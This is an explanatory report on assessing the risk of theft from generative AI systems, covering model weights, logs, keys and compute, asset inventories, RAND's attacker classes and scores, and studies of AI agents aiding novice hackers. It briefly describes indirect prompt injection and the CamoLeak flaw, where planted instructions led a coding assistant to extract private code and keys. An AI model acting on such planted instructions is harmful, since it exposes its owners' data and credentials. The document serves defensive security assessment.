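# Theft and breach of generative AI systems: judging the risk to model weights, data and other resources, and the security controls against it

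## What can be stolen from a generative AI system

A generative AI system is software that produces text, images, computer code or other content on request. Its core is a model, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. The developer sets the weights by training the model, which means running it over huge quantities of text or images and adjusting the weights a little after each batch to improve its predictions. RAND, a US research institute, describes weights as the learnable parameters that "encode the core capabilities" of a model, so once training ends they hold nearly everything the developer paid for.

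The weights are stored as a set of files. Seventy billion weights at two bytes each take up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who has the files, knows the architecture (the structure of the calculation that uses the weights) and has enough computing power can run the model. The developer may have spent months and many millions of dollars producing the files. A thief only has to copy them, which leaves the originals in place, so the owner sees nothing missing.

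### The parts of a deployed system

Customers rarely use a model on its own. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) uses "system" for something that includes at least one model as a component, such as ChatGPT, which combines a language model with a content filter. Google Cloud divides an AI system into data, infrastructure, model and application. Suppose, for example, that an insurer runs an assistant that answers customers' questions about their claims. The insurer has further trained the assistant's model on its own past letters, and runs it on machines rented from a cloud company.

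The model is stored as several kinds of file, called model artifacts: the weights, checkpoints (copies saved partway through training), configuration files, and often an adapter, a small file that holds the changes from the extra training. The insurer's adapter is worth little to a rival AI company, but a thief may be able to use it to recover text from customers' letters, because it was trained on them and models memorise some of their training data.

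Serving software loads the weights into the chips' memory, receives requests and sends back answers. It has to read the weights in usable form, so an attacker who controls it can usually read them too. Google's *Risks*, the list of threats in the company's Secure AI Framework, cites TorchServe, a common serving tool. Critical flaws in TorchServe allowed remote code execution, meaning an outsider could run their own programs on the server.

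The stored data includes the training letters, the claim files the assistant looks up and the logs of its conversations. Google notes that prompts can be much longer than web searches because people paste in whole emails or pieces of code for the model to rework. An application may also log what it fetched from connected services such as a calendar. A year of these logs may well be the most damaging thing a thief could take from the insurer.

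Connected tools let the assistant look up a policy or send an email. To use them, it needs secrets, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that grant access. An attacker who steals a secret can get into the connected system directly. Attackers can also go through the model with an indirect prompt injection, in which they plant instructions in a document or web page that the model will read, hoping it acts on them. Security researchers have shown that this can steal proprietary data, according to the generative AI profile in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), the US standards agency's voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI.

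All of this runs on the cloud host, which supplies chips, storage and the system of accounts and permissions. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found two flaws in Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running models. The first let an attacker with permission to run a custom job gain access to all the data services in a project. The second let a poisoned model, once deployed, copy out all the other fine-tuned models. Google has since fixed both. Attackers can also steal the host's computing capacity. With the insurer's access key, an attacker can run language models at the insurer's expense and resell the service, a practice known as LLMjacking.

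Attackers can also steal a developer's algorithmic insights, the methods that make training cheaper or models better. These insights are in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and RAND points out that they can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. RAND considers them harder to protect than weights, which a developer can gather on secured servers.

### Breach, exfiltration, leak and release

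A breach is access to a system or its contents by someone without authorisation. Exfiltration is copying data out to a place the attacker controls. Either can happen without the other. An intruder who uses the system's chips has committed a breach even if they copy nothing. An employee who is authorised to open the weights and copies them to a private drive has exfiltrated them without a breach. An accidental leak involves no attacker. For example, Google reports that Samsung banned ChatGPT after discovering that private source code had leaked through prompts.

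The best-known loss of weights, that of Meta's Llama model, doesn't fit these terms well. Meta gave the model to applicants it had reviewed, and in 2023 a copy appeared online for anyone to download. Google lists this as its real-world example of model exfiltration. A better fit is the entry "model weight leak" from Gipiškis and colleagues, which covers weights that a developer shares with a select group and that someone in the group passes on. Such a leak doesn't require a break-in to the developer's network, which is presumably why the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, still reported no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025.

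Some developers publish their weights on purpose, after which the weights are no longer secret and cannot be stolen. Published weights can still cause harm, and Gipiškis and colleagues stress that a developer cannot withdraw a model once its weights are out, whether it released them or they leaked. But after a deliberate release, that harm results from the decision to publish, and securing the developer's servers cannot prevent it. If the insurer started from a published model, it does not need to protect the base weights from theft. Its letters, claim files, logs, keys, rented chips and private adapter are still as exposed as before.

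Security specialists sort what they protect under three headings: confidentiality (only the right people can read something), integrity (nobody has altered it without permission) and availability (it works when people need it). Theft is mainly a failure of confidentiality. Poisoned training data is a failure of integrity, and a flood of junk requests attacks availability. Both matter here only where they help a thief, as the poisoned model on Vertex AI could have done. Stolen computing capacity doesn't fit neatly under any of the headings, since the attacker may not read or alter anything, but it still counts as theft because the attacker is using capacity the owner paid for, often with a key taken in the same break-in.

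### Risk before and after controls

NIST defines risk as a combined measure of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. Inherent risk is the level before an assessor accounts for the controls under assessment. Residual risk is what remains after the assessor accounts for those controls at their demonstrated strength.

One scoring method that Gipiškis and colleagues describe rates likelihood and severity on a scale that goes up to 5 and multiplies them. Suppose the insurer's access key is in code that forty contractors can read, and spending has no cap. An assessor might put the likelihood of misuse at 4 and the severity at 3, for an inherent risk of 12. The insurer then moves the key to a store that only the serving software can open, and sets a spending cap. If tests show that both controls work, likelihood and severity might each fall to 2, for a residual risk of 4. If the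 cap turns out to exist only in a policy document, likelihood falls to 2 but severity stays at 3, for a residual risk of 6.

Multiplying likelihood by severity can misjudge the risk to model weights because it gives the same score to a nuisance that is almost certain (5 × 1) and a disaster that is very unlikely (1 × 5), though few owners would treat them alike. The severity scale also doesn't distinguish among losses above its top threshold. In the example that Gipiškis and colleagues give, the top level begins at a death or $10 million of damage, so the theft of a model that cost $1 billion to build would score no higher than the theft of one that cost $11 million.

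### How four catalogues describe the risk

Assessors usually start from lists of AI risks published by various bodies. Four prominent lists differ considerably on what the risk of theft includes.

NIST's 2024 profile lists twelve risks, and theft of weights falls under the ninth, Information Security. That entry covers both the use of AI to help hackers and attacks on AI systems, including attacks on "the confidentiality or integrity of training data, code, or model weights". NIST calls information security "a mature field with widely accepted and standardized practices" but says conventional practices "may need to adapt or evolve". Its worked examples of the new problems are prompt injection and data poisoning, and it gives none for stolen weights. NIST asks for confidentiality only "when applicable", presumably because some weights are public. The agency is revising the parent framework,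 but its *AI Risk Management Framework* page still lists the 2024 profile.

*The AI Risk Repository*, an MIT catalogue by Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), compiles 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks and sorts them into 24 subdomains. Theft falls under two of these. Subdomain 2.1, on compromised privacy, includes "loss of confidential intellectual property". Subdomain 2.2 covers vulnerabilities in AI systems, development toolchains and hardware that lead to unauthorised access, data breaches or manipulation. Neither description includes the word "weights". Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they could not capture likelihood or severity, so an assessor can use the repository to check a list of risks for gaps but not to rank the risks. They take no position on whether ordinary security is enough.

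IBM's atlas sorts risks by origin: input, inference, output or non-technical (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025, *AI Risk Atlas*). The full list of February 2025 in IBM's *AI risk atlas* has no entry for someone who breaks in and copies a model's files. The nearest entry, IBM's *Extraction attack risk for AI*, covers an attacker who queries a model and uses the answers to build a surrogate that behaves similarly. This is close to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and it requires no access to the weights. IBM gives no reason for the gap; perhaps it regards break-ins as a matter for the general security department.

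IBM's *Mapping attacks on generative AI to business impact* also treats extraction as a fairly minor concern. It says that access controls, monitoring and rate limits significantly hamper extraction, and that an attacker with the skill to do it would probably find it easier to download an open model and customise that. This seems right for the insurer's assistant but is less convincing for the best closed models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates closed models as more capable on average than open ones, and a thief who wants that extra capability cannot get it by downloading an open model.

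Google has an entry for each route. "Model Exfiltration" is the theft of the model itself, which Google likens to stealing code. Google says the thief could be an intruder in a cloud environment, an insider, an outsider who has taken over an insider's account, or someone who holds a device with a model on it. "Model Reverse Engineering" is cloning a model from its inputs and outputs. Google's example is Alpaca, which Stanford researchers made by fine-tuning a small LLaMA model on 52,000 examples. Against exfiltration, Google's *Risk Self Assessment* lists inventories, access controls, integrity management and secure-by-default tools, which are all conventional security controls. Google Cloud says it protects its own foundation models in a similar way, with extensive access controls and detection of unauthorised actions.

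### The assumption that standard security is enough

Google treats the theft of a model as a conventional security matter. NIST does too, with a proviso, and IBM seems to do so by leaving out the break-in. All three assume, as many organisations do, that following ordinary information security practice well reduces this risk enough.

Model weights are files, and defenders have decades of experience in guarding files. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), a technical paper on catching weight theft, describes the problem as traditional in many ways. Some of the differences it lists favour the defender, because weights are large and a model server's traffic is largely predictable. The attacker's main advantage is that users expect to make an enormous number of calls to the model every day.

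NIST is also adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI components, including model weights, in the project behind its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. (A September 2026 executive order has US agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "AI".) NIST expects developers to benefit from risk management "built upon existing organizational practices". The work is unfinished, and the agency is still reviewing comments on the draft of a companion guide, the *Cyber SI Profile*.

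RAND concluded that if AI systems rapidly become more capable, securing model weights sufficiently will take far more investment than developers are on course to make by default. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated and best-resourced attackers. Conventional data-protection controls also do not cover training-data extraction, in which an attacker gets a model to reproduce what it memorised "without ever touching a data store", in the words of *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a classification for use in AI audits.

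These objections concern different assets and different attackers, so the assumption could easily hold for the insurer's keys but fail for a leading developer's weights. Testing it means asking, for each asset, who would try to steal it, whether they could get it out, what would follow, and whether the controls, as they actually stand, reduce the risk to a level the owner can accept.

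## Listing the assets, their copies and who can reach them

An assessor first needs a list of what could be stolen and where it is. EN 304 223, the December 2025 standard for AI security from the European standards body ETSI, requires developers, operators and whoever controls the data to keep "a comprehensive inventory of their assets", including how the assets connect to and depend on one another. The Cybersecurity AI Profile, a draft guide NIST published the same month, gives a more specific list for AI tools that defend against cyberattacks: models, interfaces, keys, agents (AI programs that act on a user's behalf), data, integrations and permissions. The same list suits almost any AI system.

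### How to draw up the inventory

The assessor starts by naming each asset precisely enough for a colleague to find it, for example "the weights of the support assistant, March version" rather than "AI models". The list should cover model artifacts, stored data, source code, secrets, rented computing capacity and any unpublished methods. Some systems are easy to miss because, as NIST notes, AI is increasingly built into products that an organisation already uses. Invoices and network traffic can help to find them. NIST suggests sorting traffic by whether it comes from staff, automated programs, AI tools or outside. If some of the AI traffic matches nothing on the list, an entry is probably missing.

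The next step is to find every copy of each asset and list it separately, because a thief needs only the least protected one. Copies of weights can be in storage, in the memory of the machines that run the model, in backups, checkpoints and test environments, on laptops and at suppliers. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, said that AI companies' weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops, though this would probably become rarer. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study, list extra, less secure copies of data as a separate attack vector. They note that such copies played a part in breaches at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, Uber and Heathrow Airport.

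For each copy, the assessor records which people and programs can read it. The people include contractors, the supplier's administrators and any former staff whose accounts still work. The programs include the serving software, backup jobs, monitoring tools and AI assistants. Assistants need particular care because one with access to all of a company's code can reveal parts of it to an employee who lacks permission to open them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite CamoLeak, a 2025 flaw in the coding assistant GitHub Copilot Chat that let attackers use prompt injection to extract source code and keys from private repositories. The assessor should take these entries from the systems' actual permission settings, since a policy document shows only who is supposed to have access.

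In the last column of the inventory, the assessor records which secrets open each store, where those secrets are, and whether the store contains other secrets. Suppose key A opens a store of logs, an engineer once printed key B into those logs, and key B opens the weights. Anyone who steals key A can get the weights, even though no permission setting connects key A to them. To find such chains, the assessor takes each secret in turn, lists the stores it opens and any secrets inside them, then does the same for those secrets until nothing new appears.

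### Who holds what in four arrangements

Where the model runs determines how much of this an organisation can see for itself. It may use a developer's model through an interface, by sending requests over the internet. Or it may choose an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published, and run it on its own machines or pay a hosting company to run it. A few organisations develop frontier models, the most capable in existence.

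| | Developer's model through an interface | Open-weight model at a hosting company | Open-weight model on one's own machines | Developing a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Weights** | Developer | Base weights are public; the host has any private fine-tuned version | Base weights are public; the user has any private version | Developer, plus any cloud company that runs the model |
| **Prompts, answers and logs** | User, and the developer for as long as its terms allow | User, and the host if it keeps logs | User | Developer, for all its customers |
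| **Training data** | Developer; the user's own files too if it fine-tunes | User and host, if the user fine-tunes there | User, for its own fine-tuning | Developer and its data suppliers |
| **Secrets** | User has a key to the interface | User; the host may also store keys to the user's other services | User | Developer, for its whole network |
| **Chips** | Developer or its cloud company | Host or its cloud company | User | Developer or its cloud company |

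An organisation that uses a model through the developer's API does not hold the model's weights, so its inventory consists mainly of its own data, its application code and its API key, along with the text it sends to the developer. If it fine-tunes the model through the API, the developer will usually also hold the training files and the resulting private version of the model.

A hosting company holds more of the customer's property. It has the private weights in usable form, often has the data used to train them, and may have keys that let programs at the host fetch what they need from the customer's other services. Running the model in-house removes the host from the list, but the organisation must then look after the disks, backups and administrators' accounts itself, and it still depends on outsiders for the serving software and the base weights.

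A frontier developer has the most assets and copies to list. RAND's 2024 study of weight security examined five environments where weights need protection: training, research, internal use, the public interface and installation on a customer's own premises. Each may have its own copies of the weights, and different people may be able to read them. The developer also has unpublished insights, covered in the next part of this section.

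ETSI assigns duties by role, and one organisation can have several roles. Anyone who adapts a model counts as a developer, so a company that fine-tunes a published model has a developer's duty to give "proportionate protections" to weights and training data that could be confidential. If an outside company is responsible for some of the risks, ETSI says the operator should get assurance that the company can deal with them. An operator that uses a hosting company will have to ask it for part of the inventory, because the operator cannot see the host's backups or staff accounts.

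NIST says that AI services make organisations rely more on suppliers for data, computing, software and models, but do not change the methods for listing suppliers' services. Data inventories, which NIST gives its top priority for securing AI systems, will need to include new details, such as how a training program alters data in memory. Ordinary inventory practice still covers much of what is needed, at least for assets that exist as files or accounts.

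### Why weights are easier to guard than insights

Weights are well suited to an inventory because a developer can keep them on secured servers, forbid copies elsewhere and log everything that reads them. RAND's 2024 study allows weights only on servers, never on laptops, from the second of its five security levels upwards. Their size also protects them, since nobody can memorise 140 gigabytes of weights or photograph them from a screen.

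A developer cannot list every copy of an algorithmic insight when some of the copies are in people's memories. The insight may be only a few lines of code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a training recipe, which a thief can get by copying the code, stealing a document or drawing a developer into conversation. Participants in their workshop thought that even an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism, which underlies modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

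Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest judging how hard an insight is to protect by its size and complexity, how many people need it, what form it takes and whether outsiders can infer it from the system's behaviour. They see no strong correlation between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend, so a developer can't assume its best ideas are the hardest to steal. Weights can also reveal some of the insights that went into them. The researchers therefore treat securing the weights as a starting point, with further measures added to protect insights.

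The study, which RAND published in July 2026, drew on 20 experts. Ten met in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten contributed separately; the team also held eight interviews. It identified 44 attack vectors in nine categories. Of these, 38 came from RAND's earlier work on weights. The six new ones are:

- poisoning training data so that a model later leaks secrets
- former employees
- elicitation, which means drawing out secrets in apparently innocent conversation
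- surveillance from outside a building
- surveillance devices inside it
- reading over someone's shoulder

All but the data poisoning depend on what people know, say or display while they work.

The experts rated how feasible each vector was for five classes of attacker, from amateurs (OC1) to the best-resourced state operations (OC5). They rated human intelligence threats, such as bribing or manipulating staff, as highly feasible for every class. They gave the same rating to exploiting weaknesses in how the defender manages its people and processes. Workshop participants consistently ranked human intelligence as the top threat. Several other vectors also seemed feasible for amateurs, including exposed credentials, wrong settings and former employees.

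These ratings are judgements of what attackers could do, not how often they do it. The team built its five-point scores by combining yes-or-no answers. The panel of 20 leaned heavily towards security, with three members who had expertise in human intelligence attacks and only one with expertise in AI research. Still, the finding is plausible for anything a thief can learn from a short conversation.

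The study's main principle of defence is compartmentalization, which means dividing the insights among separate groups so that one stolen account or one disloyal employee exposes only a part. It sets out five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, each meant to stop the class of attacker with the same number. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate them with a fictional Dr. Chen, who chooses training data and needs to know how a secret training recipe depends on it:

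- **ISL1:** Dr. Chen opens the recipe herself. So can anyone who steals any employee's login.
- **ISL2:** She asks her manager, and the team that owns the recipe sends a summary of the part she needs.
- **ISL3:** The recipe belongs to a compartment with a codeword and its own confidentiality agreement. The summary goes through a logged channel, and the first such transfer sets off an alert.
- **ISL4:** Two people must approve the transfer. Each compartment has its own encryption keys, and Dr. Chen's copy carries a marker that would identify it if it leaked.
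- **ISL5:** The teams work in separate secure facilities, and she doesn't know who is on the other one. Staff hand over the summary on a portable device under a two-person rule.

ISL1 and ISL2 are mostly good ordinary practice. ISL3 starts to slow work down, while ISL4 and ISL5 restrict travel and remote work and may need government help. The experts mostly agreed that strong measures against states were necessary and costly, but disagreed on whether the protection was worth the cost to a particular organisation. Thiergart, who co-leads a task force on the highest level of security for AI companies, argued that the extreme compartmentalization typical of US government programmes would reduce the industry's productivity too much.

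The assessor's entry for an insight should therefore name the people who know it, including those who have left, as well as the files that describe it.

### An inventory for an invented company

Brackwater is an invented company that answers customers' messages for online shops. It fine-tuned all 70 billion parameters (weights) of a published model on past conversations, and pays one hosting company to run the result. The weights take up 140 GB. Brackwater also keeps 3 million customer transcripts and 40 access keys at the same host. If the average transcript takes up 6 kilobytes, or roughly a thousand words, the transcripts total 18 GB, about an eighth of the size of the weights.

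Brackwater's first draft of the inventory lists the model, the transcripts and the keys. The list gets longer when Brackwater searches its storage, permission settings and laptops.

| Asset | Copies | Who and what can read or use it | Keys that open it directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fine-tuned weights, 140 GB** | Host's model store; memory of the serving machines; backup; a checkpoint of the same size in an old test project | Serving and backup software; four engineers; host's administrators | 4 model-store keys; 2 administrator keys |
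| **3 million transcripts, 18 GB** | Host's database; backup; 200,000 in the old test project; 50,000 on an analyst's laptop | Support assistant; backup software; eleven staff; host's administrators | 9 database keys; 2 administrator keys (the laptop has its own password) |
| **40 access keys** | Host's secret store; several in settings files; one administrator key in the error logs | Support assistant; four engineers; everyone who can read the logs | 2 administrator keys |
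| **Error logs** | Host's log store; a monitoring company that works for the host | Four engineers; six contractors; the monitoring company | 3 log-store keys; 2 administrator keys |
| **Rented computing capacity** | None | Any program with a request key | 22 request keys; 2 administrator keys |

The old test project is a typical forgotten copy. An engineer set it up for the fine-tuning and nobody deleted it, so it still contains a complete checkpoint and some of the transcripts. The analyst's laptop holds another. Such copies often have no owner, and the assessor has to search storage for them because asking people will not reveal them. Searching by file size works well for weights, since few other files at a company like Brackwater come near 140 GB. It works less well for transcripts, because the 50,000 on the laptop take up 300 MB, less than many videos.

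Inventories also tend to miss keys inside logs and code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues repeat an earlier RAND figure that 5.5 of every 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) on the code-sharing site GitHub contain unprotected secrets. An AI application's logs are also likely to contain secrets, because they may record everything an agent read or typed. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that stored agent records at the coding company Cursor contained usable credentials. At Brackwater, an engineer tracing a fault printed an administrator key into the error logs. This raised the number of keys that open everything from the two on record to five, because anyone with one of the three log-store keys can read the administrator key and use it. The six contractors and the monitoring company can also read and use it.

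The first draft omitted the monitoring company, because Brackwater has no contract with it. It also omitted the cloud company that rents machines to the host. Attackers can get in through a supplier's own suppliers. In one of the October 2026 breaches at the hosting company Fireworks AI, they came in through its cloud provider, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). Brackwater therefore needs to ask its host which other companies store or process its files, which of their staff can read them, and how long each copy lasts after Brackwater deletes its own.

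## Judging which attackers could succeed

Once the inventory shows what a thief could take and where it is, the assessor has to judge who could take it. Most of the vocabulary for this comes from RAND's study of how to protect frontier models, *Securing AI Model Weights* by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024). Its five classes of attacker also appear in RAND's 2026 study of algorithmic insights and in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* by Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025). The 2024 study scored how feasible each kind of attack is for each class. Those scores are more than two years old, and AI tools have since changed what a beginner can do, so an assessor has to understand how RAND arrived at them before deciding which to raise.

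### How RAND built its scores

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security, and four were independent AI experts who had worked at such companies. Six were government security specialists, six came from the security industry, and two specialised in insider threats. RAND asked the experts for estimates, showed them draft scores, and then held workshops where they could argue about the scores.

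Each published score is a rough average of the experts' opinions, which the researchers call a "center of mass", and excludes any opinion that conflicted with recorded attacks. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, concentrating on the scores they thought were wrong, so a single score may rest on the views of a few people.

The five classes, called operational capacities, describe operations rather than people, so the same capable criminal group might run an OC2 operation against a company it has little interest in and an OC3 operation against one it badly wants to steal from.

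| Class | People | Time | Budget | Typical operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OC1** | One, with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks by better hackers |
| **OC2** | One, broadly capable in security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| **OC3** | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, insiders |
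| **OC4** | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| **OC5** | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

Insiders fit awkwardly into OC3. A disgruntled researcher has far less money and hacking skill than a criminal group but already has access to the systems. Nevo and colleagues put insiders and criminal groups in the same category because defending against either takes a similar investment, although the defences only partly overlap.

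The researchers then listed 38 attack vectors in nine categories. A vector qualified if they found evidence that someone had used it, if several experts vouched for cases that are not public, or if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely. Each category includes some quite ordinary attacks:

- **Running unauthorised code (4 vectors):** exploiting a flaw in out-of-date media software on an employee's home computer.
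- **Compromising existing credentials (4):** tricking an employee into typing a password into a fake login page.
- **Undermining the access control system (4):** forging the tokens by which a cloud service recognises its users.
- **Bypassing the main security system (3):** opening a database that somebody left online without a password.
- **AI-specific attacks (5):** prompting an assistant that can run code into running the attacker's commands.
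- **Nontrivial access to data or networks (3):** working out a password from the sound of typing, picked up by a phone's microphone.
- **Unauthorised physical access (7):** posing as a cleaner and attaching a keystroke recorder to a computer.
- **Supply chain attacks (3):** hiding malicious code in a package that the company builds into its own software.
- **Human intelligence (5):** bribing an employee.

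RAND chose attack vectors relevant to stealing weights, so it left out data poisoning and any prompt injection that does not run code. An attacker who wants customers' transcripts may well use prompt injection, so an assessor who applies RAND's list to transcripts has to add it.

### What a score means

Each vector has a score from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. The score estimates how likely a single operation by that class is to succeed with that vector against a single target. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80% and 5 means more than 80%.

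The hypothetical target is an average technology company with only the security available to everyone, such as multifactor authentication and commercial security software. If an attack vector consists of defeating a particular defence, the experts assumed that the company has that defence.

An attack counts as a success if it directly advances the theft of the weights, even if the attacker still needs other attacks to obtain them. Suppose an attacker runs a program on an employee's laptop. The attack succeeds if the laptop gives the attacker a way towards the servers that store the weights, and fails if the laptop has no useful access.

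The estimate also accounts for whether the attacker would be willing to go ahead, given the cost and the risk of getting caught. A state agency could find people with guns, so reluctance is presumably one reason an armed break-in scores only 2 for OC4.

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Social engineering** (deceiving staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Known flaw that the company has not patched** | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
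| **Exposed credentials** | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| **Extra, less secure copies** | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| **Finding individual zero-days** (flaws the software's maker does not know about) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| **Bribes and cooperation** | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| **Candidate placement** (getting a spy hired) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| **Side-channel attacks** (reading secrets from power use, sound or radio emissions) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

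Amateurs score 1 on 28 of the 38 vectors and never score above 3. They score 3, which means roughly an even chance of success, on each of the three vectors in the top rows above. Top-priority state operations score 5 on 20 vectors. On nine vectors, every attacker up to OC3 scores 1 and at least one class of state operation scores higher (the study's text gives eight, but its table shows nine). A company that no state would target can largely ignore those nine.

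Each score in the OC3 column reflects whichever OC3 attacker is best at that attack. The score for zero-days probably describes a criminal group, while the score for physical access may describe an employee, so no single attacker is likely to have every ability in the column.

RAND also treats a score of 1 as "likely infeasible" when it decides which defences each security level needs. That label is generous, because the score covers chances of success up to 20%. A company would be unlikely to ignore a 20% chance of losing its weights, and even a much smaller chance matters if enough attackers try.

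### From one operation to a year of attempts

Each score is a broad band for one step against an imaginary company, not a probability of theft. To estimate the chance of a complete theft, an assessor has to judge how likely each step is to succeed at the real company, assuming the earlier steps have worked, and multiply those probabilities. Multiplying the scores instead would count the earlier attacks twice, because the experts had already allowed for whether the attacker could carry out any attacks that had to come first.

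At Brackwater, the company whose administrator key ended up in its error logs, a thief might start by stealing the login of one of the six contractors who can read the logs. Suppose an attempt has a 30% chance of working. The thief then has a 50% chance of finding the key and opening the model store with it, and after that a one-in-three chance of copying out 140 GB before anyone intervenes. The chance q that one operation succeeds is 0.3 × 0.5 × 1/3, or 5%.

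Over a year Brackwater may face many such operations. Each fails with probability 1 − q. If there are n of them and their outcomes are independent, all of them fail with probability (1 − q)^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − q)^n

With q at 5% and 20 attempts, the chance that they all fail is 0.95^20, or about 36%. Brackwater therefore has about a 64% chance of losing its weights within the year, even though each attempt is very likely to fail.

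The yearly chance of a successful attack depends heavily on q. With 20 attempts, it is 18% if q is 1% and 99% if q is 20%. Both values of q fall in the band for a score of 1, so an assessor can learn very little about a year's risk from a low score without an estimate of the number of attempts and a much narrower estimate of q.

Independence is a strong assumption. If twenty groups use the same attack against the same defence, they will probably all fail or all succeed, and the yearly chance stays close to 5%. Brackwater might also notice a failed attempt and fix the weakness. Attempts by different groups using different routes are closer to independent. For most companies the true figure will be between the two extremes, which here are 5% and 64%.

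The number of attempts is usually the hardest thing to estimate. Murray and colleagues split it into the number of attackers who carry out this type of attack and the number of attempts each makes in a year. They then multiply by the chance of success and the damage per success to get an expected yearly loss. An assessor can do the same for a single company, using its records of blocked logins and scans as a guide to the weaker attackers, but these records will reveal little about states. According to RAND, the top cyber-capable nations can mount OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, but that presumably covers all their targets, so the assessor still has to guess how many would be aimed at this company.

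### Where the experts agreed and disagreed

Experts differed little on the digital attacks, the first four categories in the list above. They also agreed more about OC1 to OC3 than about states. They shared a concern about insiders, which evidently extended well beyond the panel's two insider specialists.

Experts disagreed much more about physical access, supply chains, human intelligence and less common ways into a network. Side-channel attacks were particularly disputed. Many experts think a side channel is too slow to carry a whole set of weights, but it could still carry the key that decrypts them.

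The panel also disagreed about "direct access to zero-days at scale", which means that a state has a large stock of unpublished software flaws. China, for example, has a law that requires people who find such flaws to tell the state before they tell the software's maker. Nevo and colleagues argue that an attacker with 50 zero-days can also break the monitoring software and backup defences that would have caught an attacker with only two.

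The experts mostly agreed that they did not know how feasible the AI-specific attack vectors were. Their views on model extraction, in which an attacker works out the weights from the model's answers, ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible. The scores for distillation are also uncertain.

A company like Brackwater, whose main threats are criminals and careless staff, can therefore rely on the scores the experts agreed on most, but a frontier developer depends on the scores for state attackers, where the experts agreed least.

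RAND gives several reasons to think the scores may be too low, and most of them concern states:

- State-backed intrusions usually go on for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.
- Analysts often price an attack as if the attacker had to start from nothing, at perhaps $500,000 for a flaw in the Chrome browser. A state that already has the flaw can use it again for much less.
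- Attackers probably have methods that the experts have never heard of, and new ones will appear.
- The scores assume a foreign state working in secret. A developer whose own government is willing to use its powers against companies at home would be much harder to defend.

These are good reasons to expect an error in one direction, but they don't show how large it is. The scores could also err in the other direction, because they assume a target with basic security and a frontier developer should have more than that. The assessor could reasonably treat a state's score as the middle of a wide range and check whether the decision would change at either end.

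### What AI tools have changed

The experts gave their scores when AI was a poor hacker. Cybench is a set of 40 exercises in which the player breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of text. The best scores on it rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, according to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*. (Irregular is a security company whose chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the 2024 RAND study.)

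A model that solves exercises doesn't necessarily help a beginner commit a crime, and the first large trial of this found little effect. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, gave 157 people three complete attacks to carry out between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. Most differences were too small to distinguish from chance, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without AI. The models refused some requests from half of the people who had access to them.

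That result was soon out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running models available in April 2026. Claude Code solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had been given eight hours. The researchers used simple prompts with no real security knowledge and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

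The models had improved, but people were also using them differently. With a chatbot, a novice has to understand the advice, type it in and debug it. An agent runs the commands itself, reads the error messages and tries something else. As a result, the novice's lack of skill had largely stopped mattering for these tasks.

There are two reasons for caution. The challenges had no defenders to watch for intruders or cut them off. The researchers also operated the agent themselves, so the study did not measure how many novices could install it and keep it running. Sperisen and colleagues think doing so is quickly becoming easier, partly because chatbots can help with the installation.

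Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The share of attackers rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. The least skilled used about 16 different techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, so the range of techniques an attacker uses is no longer a good indication of their skill. The sample includes only Anthropic customers who were caught and left enough detail to study, and some of the rise could come from changes in what Anthropic was able to detect.

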